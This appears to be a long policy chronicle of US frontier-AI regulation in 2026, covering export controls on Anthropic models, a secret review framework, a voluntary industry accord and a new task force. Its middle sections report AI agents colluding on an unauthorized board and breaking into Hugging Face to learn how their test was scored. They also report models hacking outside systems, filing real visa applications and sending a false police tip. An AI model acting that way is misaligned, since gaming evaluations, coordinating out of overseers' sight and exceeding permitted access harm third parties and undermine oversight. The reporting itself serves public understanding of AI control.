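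Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The directive followed a warning to senior officials from an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which did not name the company. Press reports said Amazon's chief executive was involved in raising the alarm. Amazon's motives would be hard to judge, because it competes with Anthropic in building AI models but is also one of its largest investors and sells access to Claude. If the reports are right, one executive's private warning, which the public could not examine, helped start the strongest federal action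 yet against an AI model.

#### How the letter worked

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an is-informed letter usually involves four steps:

1. Commerce finds an unacceptable risk that an item covered by its regulations will reach a forbidden user or serve a forbidden purpose, such as work for a foreign military intelligence agency.
2. Its export bureau, BIS, privately tells the company which item and which transfers now need a license. It does not have to publish a draft or take comments.
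3. The company stops those transfers unless BIS grants it a license. Ignoring the letter can bring civil or criminal penalties.
4. Commerce later exempts some customers, withdraws the letter, or replaces it with a public rule for the whole industry.

The letter could apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If someone in Texas gives controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawful permanent residents generally do not count as foreign persons under this rule.

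The rule is fairly easy to follow for blueprints kept in a locked room, but much harder for an AI model that other software uses automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might break the rule if a foreign employee used a sales or coding tool that sent requests to Fable 5, even if the employee never opened the model directly.

#### Why lawyers doubted it

Commerce had sent many is-informed letters about chips and chipmaking equipment, but this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the move as stretching laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. Mayer Brown identified several problems.

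Commerce first had to show that the models were covered items. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, which clearly includes instructions for making a missile part. Commerce did not identify what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary for. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 had covered some models' weights but not treated the model itself as technology.

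Using a model over the internet may not be an export either, because the customer gets answers while the weights stay on the company's computers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code, and that advice was still on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. That suggests at least some lawmakers thought BIS did not already have it.

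The letter's scope raised further doubt. One of its two legal grounds was a regulation on military intelligence agencies in particular countries, including China and Russia, but Commerce used it to restrict every foreign person, including Canadians with no military ties. The other ground was stronger, because the 2018 law lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown also accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

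Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that officials had acted outside their powers altogether. Challengers have to make that argument because the 2018 law shields most export decisions from ordinary court review.

#### The partial release and the withdrawal

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. More than 100 institutions regained access, including organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained blocked.

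This meant the government had released the version with fewer safeguards first. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models, because Mythos 5 went to known organizations while anyone could have signed up for Fable 5. But the administration gave no explanation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

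Commerce withdrew the whole directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). The restriction had lasted 18 days. Courts then had much less reason to decide whether Commerce had the power to impose it, so officials could claim that power again.

### The approval of customers for GPT-5.6

Also on June 26, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of trusted partners at first. It had shown the government what the model could do before launch, and officials had asked for the limit. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and expected to make the model more widely available in the following weeks.

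Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of customers. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. PYMNTS, summarizing a Politico report, wrote that the administration had pressured the company and would approve the partners itself. In either case, OpenAI had good reason to agree, because Commerce had just shut down a competitor's models.

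The arrangement resembled the review in the June 2026 order. But agencies had not yet designed that review, so no written rules covered which customers qualified or how long the limit could last.

Federal officials intervened with OpenAI despite its political connections, which included Greg and Anna Brockman's gift to the main super PAC supporting Trump. Those connections may still have helped, since OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a legal order. Timing could also explain the difference, because Fable 5 was already on sale when officials acted, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6 and could still change its plans.

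### Why executives began to ask for rules

Many technology companies had objected to the government's methods before June. When Anthropic challenged its designation in March, four trade associations that represent much of the industry filed a brief supporting the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, and the free-market Cato Institute also filed in support, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These groups disagree about much of AI policy, but each could imagine an official using the same power against a company it cared about.

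The events of June made the problem more urgent. Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that this case-by-case approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Biden's order required reports but never stopped a release. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that includes leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process" and did not want each release to depend on a one-off license.

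With written rules, a developer could plan a release date, know what it had to fix, promise customers that a product would stay available, and expect competitors to face the same test. Politico's sources said companies were afraid even to press the White House for answers, in case officials responded with export controls. One adviser to large AI companies described them as "walking on eggshells".

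Lekas asked for predictability, however, and a company could want a clear, formal process while opposing fines, compulsory tests or a power to block releases. Many of the executives also spoke anonymously, so it is hard to know how many had changed their minds.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion on the Trump administration's earlier dismissal of AI's risks. He said it had not hired the necessary experts or prepared for models like these, and now relied on an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". That is too harsh on CAISI, which was already testing unreleased models, though its tests had not given officials a public standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Khan also described an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". This was nearly true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models that week, but stopped being true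 within days.

### Emergency action or arbitrary power?

The case for acting quickly is strongest for the export directive. If a jailbreak gave the public a tool for hacking hospitals or power companies, officials could not spend months writing a rule while attackers used it. A mistaken order could be reversed, as this one was. The government may also have had evidence it could not publish without teaching people how to repeat the jailbreak.

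Officials could have explained their standard without describing the jailbreak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that Commerce could have ended speculation about its motives with public guidance on the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether similar models would face the same limits. Without that guidance, some people suspected that the government had targeted Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, though there is no direct proof that it did. But if Anthropic was right that other models had similar weaknesses, officials needed a reason for restricting only Anthropic.

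The directive was also poorly suited to the danger, because American criminals could have used the same jailbreak as foreign ones, but export law let Commerce restrict only foreigners. The order protected against American attackers only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. Just Security suggested that Commerce might have had no better tool, because the administration had refused to consider broader safety rules.

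The Pentagon has a weaker claim to have faced an emergency. It had used Claude under the same two restrictions for more than a year, and it gave itself six months to stop. If it could not accept Anthropic's terms, it could have dropped the contract and bought another company's model, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Hegseth's concern about depending on a supplier that might refuse a lawful mission was reasonable, but it was a much better reason to choose another supplier than to tell every defense contractor to cut ties with Anthropic.

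A statute could allow fast action without leaving so much to officials' discretion. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, for example, would expire unless renewed, and companies could challenge them.

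## July to September 2026: an unpublished review framework and a voluntary accord

On August 4, 2026, the White House showed AI companies its rules for reviewing new models, giving executives the formal process they had asked for in June. It did not publish the rules. That summer, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and by September some company leaders wanted the whole industry to slow down. Trump refused, and on September 29 he and the leaders of six companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

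### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

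OpenAI's researchers traced the problem to early May, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Agents struggling with their tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They later used these notes to share partly finished attacks and divide the work.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems three times, and it reported a fourth case in September. In early August Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had done the same during a hacking test, when it got onto the internet, found a flaw in another company's service and made unauthorized changes there. Irregular, the firm whose faulty setup had given the model internet access, said that Anthropic's cases had a similar cause and that Meta's model had not escaped from a secure environment.

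These incidents did not cause the August framework, which Trump had told officials to write in June. They had more influence on the accord, which includes a promise about models that hack on their own. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball credits the Hugging Face attack with starting the push for safety measures that led up to the September meeting.

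### What is known about the August framework

Trump's June order had given agencies until August 1 to design the review. Three days after that deadline, officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies. The administration had no plans to publish the document, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that day. The public knows its terms only through people who attended or spoke to those who did. According to Nolan and the press reports she cites:

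- The review covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
- The model should be as close to ready for launch as possible. Officials did not want early versions from partway through training.
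- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access to it in detail.

Some of this was already happening. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9, and Google gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber later that month. The framework gave these arrangements a common set of terms.

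Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but it remains unclear whose employees this means. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own. If she is right, this may be the most demanding term in the framework, because AI companies often use their models internally before releasing them. It would be an ordinary security precaution if it covered only government employees.

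A government review of a nearly finished model would also come too late to prevent some accidents during testing. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and an unreleased model was partly responsible.

### Objections to the framework

Critics with different views of regulation disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding safety rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

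Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. The June order does not authorize licensing. But the Commerce Department had shut off two of Anthropic's models weeks earlier, so a company could reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined.

Officials have good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. If they published the test of a model's hacking abilities, a developer could train a model to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn which skills the government considers most dangerous. Those reasons do not justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the way officials choose trusted partners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, publishes its rules for power plants but keeps details of the plants'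 defenses against attack secret.

Smaller developers worried about competition. Nolan was told that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework, and that those companies would compete with everyone who wasn't. Early access to a new model could also let a security firm on the list of trusted partners build products around it before its rivals had seen it.

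Open-model developers disagreed about whether the framework helped or hurt them. Leaving open models out would spare these companies the delay and expense of a review, which could help those trying to catch up with the leaders. However, some feared that customers would prefer closed models they saw as "government-approved", and some did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

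Excluding American developers' open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models because a company can't withdraw them afterward, as it can a closed model. The exclusion makes more sense for Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open models worry Washington most. They were unlikely to volunteer for an American government review, and officials can download and test their models as soon as they are released.

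### The FRONTIER Act as an alternative

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act twelve days before the White House meeting. Their bill takes the opposite approach on almost every point critics raised. Its definitions and duties would be public and binding, and a civilian official in the Commerce Department would oversee them. Trahan said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", and objected to burying it "inside the national security apparatus".

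The administration had practical reasons to involve the National Security Agency, which has hacking expertise and secret information that the Commerce Department may lack. But the need for that expertise does not settle who should be in charge, because the agency could run classified tests for a civilian official who makes the decision and answers questions from Congress.

The two approaches could also coexist, because the framework covers access to a model shortly before launch and the bill mostly covers how a company manages catastrophic risks year-round. Congress had not passed the bill or any other broad AI safety law when Trump met the company leaders in September.

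### The September argument over slowing down

Senior administration officials had also met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, less than two months before the elections, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

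Some AI developers also called for a slower pace, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic became the best-known advocate. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack.

A company has little reason to slow down alone, because its rivals would gain customers and researchers. Advocates of a slowdown therefore want the leading developers to act together, but an agreement between competitors may be illegal. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one.

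On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, xAI. They argued that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Under their theory, customers who pay for the best available model lose out if companies agree to hold back better ones.

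Federal antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. But the subscribers must prove there was an agreement, and several executives can publicly call for a slower pace without having made one. Companies may also jointly ask the government for new rules, even ones that would reduce competition, because courts generally treat this as protected petitioning. A private promise between companies to delay new models by six months would be much riskier, even if its purpose were good. The suit could discourage even legitimate safety talks, since defending an antitrust case is expensive.

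Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable too, because if every developer slowed down at once, the leaders would keep their lead. But some of the companies' decisions in September were costly. OpenAI halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on September 28 because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it had not stopped competing.

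Trump rejected a slowdown. He described AI as a race with China in which there would be no "second place". At the America.gov launch on September 29, he promised never to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said "we're leading by a lot". The week before, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China because the United States was ahead.

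His argument has force against a slowdown by American companies alone, which would give Chinese developers time to catch up. It is weaker against a slowdown that China also joined. A country with a large lead can also take time for safety with less risk of being overtaken than one that is barely ahead. Nor does his argument address limits that would cause little delay, such as a rule on how developers must isolate agents during hacking tests.

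### What the six companies signed

Later on September 29, more than 30 people, most of them technology leaders, met with Trump at the White House. Six signed the accord with him: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it builds its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) pointed out.

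The document has fewer than 400 words. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

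Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
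2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It, too, must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

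The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

This structure resembles the way large public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee of independent directors. But financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write, and a federally supervised board inspects the auditors. Under the accord, the companies will write the standards together, each company picks its own auditor, and no equivalent board inspects the auditors.

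An even bigger limitation is that the auditor checks only whether a company's controls work "as intended" by the company, not whether they are good enough. A developer could promise very little, do exactly that, and pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, verification firms would have to judge whether the precautions were adequate.

Even so, an audit of this kind might have helped in the summer. OpenAI wrongly believed that its agents were isolated, and Irregular had misconfigured a test environment. A competent outsider might have found these faults before the models did.

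The board committee's value will vary by company. Independent directors can force a reluctant chief executive to act, but they have less power where one person can replace them. Zuckerberg, for instance, controls a majority of shareholder votes at Meta.

### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

All six companies except xAI had already made voluntary promises to the Biden White House in 2023. The table compares the two sets of promises.

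| | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first and 16 by July 2024, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft | Six |
| When companies check their models | Before release | During training and deployment |
| Models that hack on their own | No specific promise | Companies ensure that their models do not do this |
| Outside experts | Help test models | Assess whether the company's controls work |
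| Oversight inside the company | No specific promise | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Information for the public | Reports on capabilities and limitations | None promised in the four steps |
| Sharing information | With other companies, governments and researchers | Regular meetings among the companies |
| Protecting model weights, marking AI content, and research on bias and privacy | Included | Not among the four steps |
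| Penalty for a breach | None | None |
| Future laws | The promises last until regulations on the same issues take effect | Putting the steps into law may make sense later |

The accord is narrower but more specific about who inside a company is responsible. In 2023 nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept their commitments, so Wang and colleagues could use only public information. An auditor with access to a company's systems could learn far more than an outsider reading its website. But the public may learn less than before, because the auditor reports to the board and none of the four steps requires the company to publish the results.

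Dropping the promise to share information with governments is a loss, though the companies' agreements with CAISI and the August framework partly make up for it. Monitoring during training is an improvement, because it could catch, long before a release, the kind of problem that began at OpenAI in May.

It is uncertain how much the companies had to change. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to. The steps also overlap with California's SB 53 and the audit requirement in Illinois, so the companies were promising the president some of what state laws required of them, but the accord lacks those laws' penalties.

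### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Asked about enforcement, he argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused them. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

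The omission matters because the FTC is the agency best placed to make a voluntary promise legally enforceable. It can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when a company broke its own privacy policy. In theory it could treat a broken safety pledge the same way, but the accord's wording would make that difficult, since a company could argue about whether its controls had been "robust" or its auditor "independent".

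Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He added that companies cannot simply ignore such codes when demands for regulation are growing. Depending on the case, a court might also consider the accord when deciding what precautions a careful developer would take.

An advocacy group and a law firm had already filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the break-in violated California's computer crime law and that the agents' autonomy was no defense. The state of California also sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Neither case depends on the accord. If they succeed, they will give developers a financial reason to control their agents, which is stronger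 than a moral obligation.

The signers disagreed about what they had started. Amodei called the accord "a start", said the technology had "very real risks", and told reporters that how to address them was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also said the companies would do more. Musk joked that they had agreed to "grading each other's homework", which fairly describes the meetings on standards but not the outside audits. David Sacks, by contrast, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

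The text includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Supporters of regulation can cite this as an admission that voluntary steps may not be enough, but it commits nobody to support a bill. Trump still opposed new legislation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

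Outside experts were also divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" just after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

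The accord gave the companies most of what OpenAI had asked for in March 2025, when it proposed a "purely voluntary" relationship with the government. This does not prove that the companies dictated the terms, because Trump had opposed binding limits since his first week in office, and Anthropic signed the accord even though it wanted it to go further. The accord let Trump respond to public alarm five weeks before an election without giving the government any new power over the industry.

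### What has happened since the signing

The four steps have no deadlines, and a company can carry them out without announcing that it has hired an auditor or formed a committee, so progress is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. The accord probably had little to do with this, because the company had halted GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it signed.

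The promised meetings between companies still carry some legal risk. Competitors commonly write technical standards together, but talks about safety could easily turn to when each company plans to release its next model. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about such cooperation opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but said that guidance from regulators would help.

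Two weeks after the signing, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but wrote that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. One was who would watch over the companies. On the day of the signing, Trump had said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On October 4 he announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

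## October to December 2026: a new White House task force and a new Congress

Trump's new task force, which he named the "Super Intelligence Force", has told AI companies to report their accidents and has commissioned a study of AI's risks, but it has no legal powers of its own. On November 3, with polls showing that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, Democrats won both houses of Congress. From January 2027 they can investigate the administration's AI policy without its consent, but to pass a safety law they will need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Two lawsuits filed in November and a bill to ban superintelligence seek more than Congress has so far been willing to consider.

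### Who runs the task force

Trump put Jay Clayton in charge on October 4. Clayton also became AI czar, the position David Sacks had left in March, while remaining director of national intelligence. According to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), he was previously the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

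That background suits the job in some ways. The commission makes public companies disclose their problems and have outsiders audit their accounts, which is roughly what the September accord calls for from AI companies. An intelligence director can also see secret evidence about hacking and about Chinese AI. But Clayton's legal authority covers the intelligence agencies and gives him no power over private companies, and his expertise is less useful for questions about jobs or children's use of chatbots. Representative Lori Trahan had objected in the summer to putting AI oversight inside the national security apparatus.

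Trump named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sacks as members. Hegseth, Bessent and Sacks had each wanted the May executive order to do something different. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says part of the group's job is to reconcile these "fiercely divided" Cabinet factions.

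Trump told the group to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority or budget, so any legal force has to come from its members' own agencies.

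Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has the most to offer the task force because it can demand documents from companies as well as sue them. He had already opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. As of October 4, Stan reported, the agency expected to issue formal demands within weeks. Ferguson has to cooperate with two companies that he is also investigating, which could make them take the task force more seriously or make them careful about what they tell it. The reason for including METR in the investigation is less clear from outside, because its report on the Hugging Face attack is one of the main public sources on what happened. Other evaluators may hesitate to publish such reports if doing so could lead to a federal investigation.

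### The demand for incident reports

The task force's first action followed an accident at Anthropic. The company had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October.

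Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that this incident prompted the task force to act. The task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

They did not say what would happen to a company that stayed silent. No federal statute requires AI developers to report accidents of this kind, although California's SB 53 requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state. The administration could still punish a company through contracts or export licenses, as it had done to Anthropic earlier in the year.

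"Immediately" is also ambiguous. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the delay much, and might reward companies that monitor their models less closely.

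At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and put Michael in charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic might hesitate to confide in him because he made the Pentagon's case for calling the company a supply chain risk. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

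The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to assess AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Sacks and Michael Kratsios, two of the officials most closely identified with light regulation, co-chair the council and will oversee the study. The task force's own report will cover AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibility for them. It is due 120 days after the task force adopted the charter, around February 12, 2027.

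#### What counts as losing control

The most detailed federal guidance that month came from outside the task force. NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly issued voluntary advice on October 16 for handling accidents that happen while developers train and test AI agents, Hoefer reports.

They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. If an outsider tricks a model into misbehaving, that doesn't count, because the model was following someone's instructions. Anthropic's visa applications would probably count.

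The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart a system.

Hoefer argues that a collection of such reports would show which safeguards fail repeatedly and give insurers, courts and standards bodies real events to learn from. He also warns that a candid report explains what failed, who knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to find out. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to write as little as possible, and nothing in a voluntary system prevents it from doing so.

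### What Americans said about AI

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) on October 8. In the poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", so a Republican in Congress who votes for stricter rules would not necessarily be defying Republican voters.

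In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Because that figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, it does not show how many expect a catastrophe. Our World in Data compared five differently worded surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

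These polls measure what people think about AI when asked, which is different from what decides their vote. Hardly any voters in the New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue.

Local votes on data centers showed stronger feelings. CNBC counted 41 data center ballot measures in 10 states on November 3, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so these votes are weak evidence of what people want Congress to do about AI safety. They do suggest that the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the largest technology companies signed in March, did not reassure many people who would live near data centers.

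### What the new Congress can do

Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's November 17 count. The count left out some seats, but the margins are large enough to show what Democrats can do alone and where they will need help.

| Action | Votes needed | Republican votes needed, on that count | Does Trump have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
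| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Control of the committee | None | No |
| Pass a bill in the House | A majority | None | Not at this stage |
| End a Senate filibuster, which can block most bills | 60 senators | At least 5 | Not at this stage |
| Turn a bill into law over a veto | Two-thirds of both houses | At least 34 in the House and 12 in the Senate | No |

Investigations are therefore the most certain result of the election. Democrats will chair every committee from January and decide what each one examines. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal had already begun asking how the Commerce Department approved chip sales to China, but members of the minority usually cannot force anyone to answer. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to look at several agencies:

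- At Commerce, they will probably ask about chip licenses and about CAISI, the body that tests AI models. It now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Lawmakers may ask whether changes in its leadership and staff have weakened its independence.
- At the Pentagon, they are likely to examine how the military uses AI in planning, and whether the department's relations with AI developers have influenced what it buys.
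- At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, they may ask how staff cuts have affected its response to AI-enabled attacks, and what happened to the information-sharing center promised in the 2025 action plan.

The firm also expects the companies to face questions, including how they test models before release and monitor them afterward, and whether they host Chinese open models. It advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. An unenforceable promise such as the accord could still embarrass a company whose internal emails show that it broke the promise.

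Subpoenas will probably work better on companies than on the administration. An official who refuses to testify can tie a committee up in court for months or years, and criminal contempt cases depend on the Justice Department, which Trump controls.

### Is a federal safety law now likely?

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thinks the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, partly because the industry's super PACs did so poorly. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues more cautiously that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

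Smith also notes that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote, and connects the fall to the coming change in Congress. If Smith is right, investors expect Democratic control to matter. But they could have been worrying about taxes or limits on data centers, so the fall is weak evidence about the chances of a safety law.

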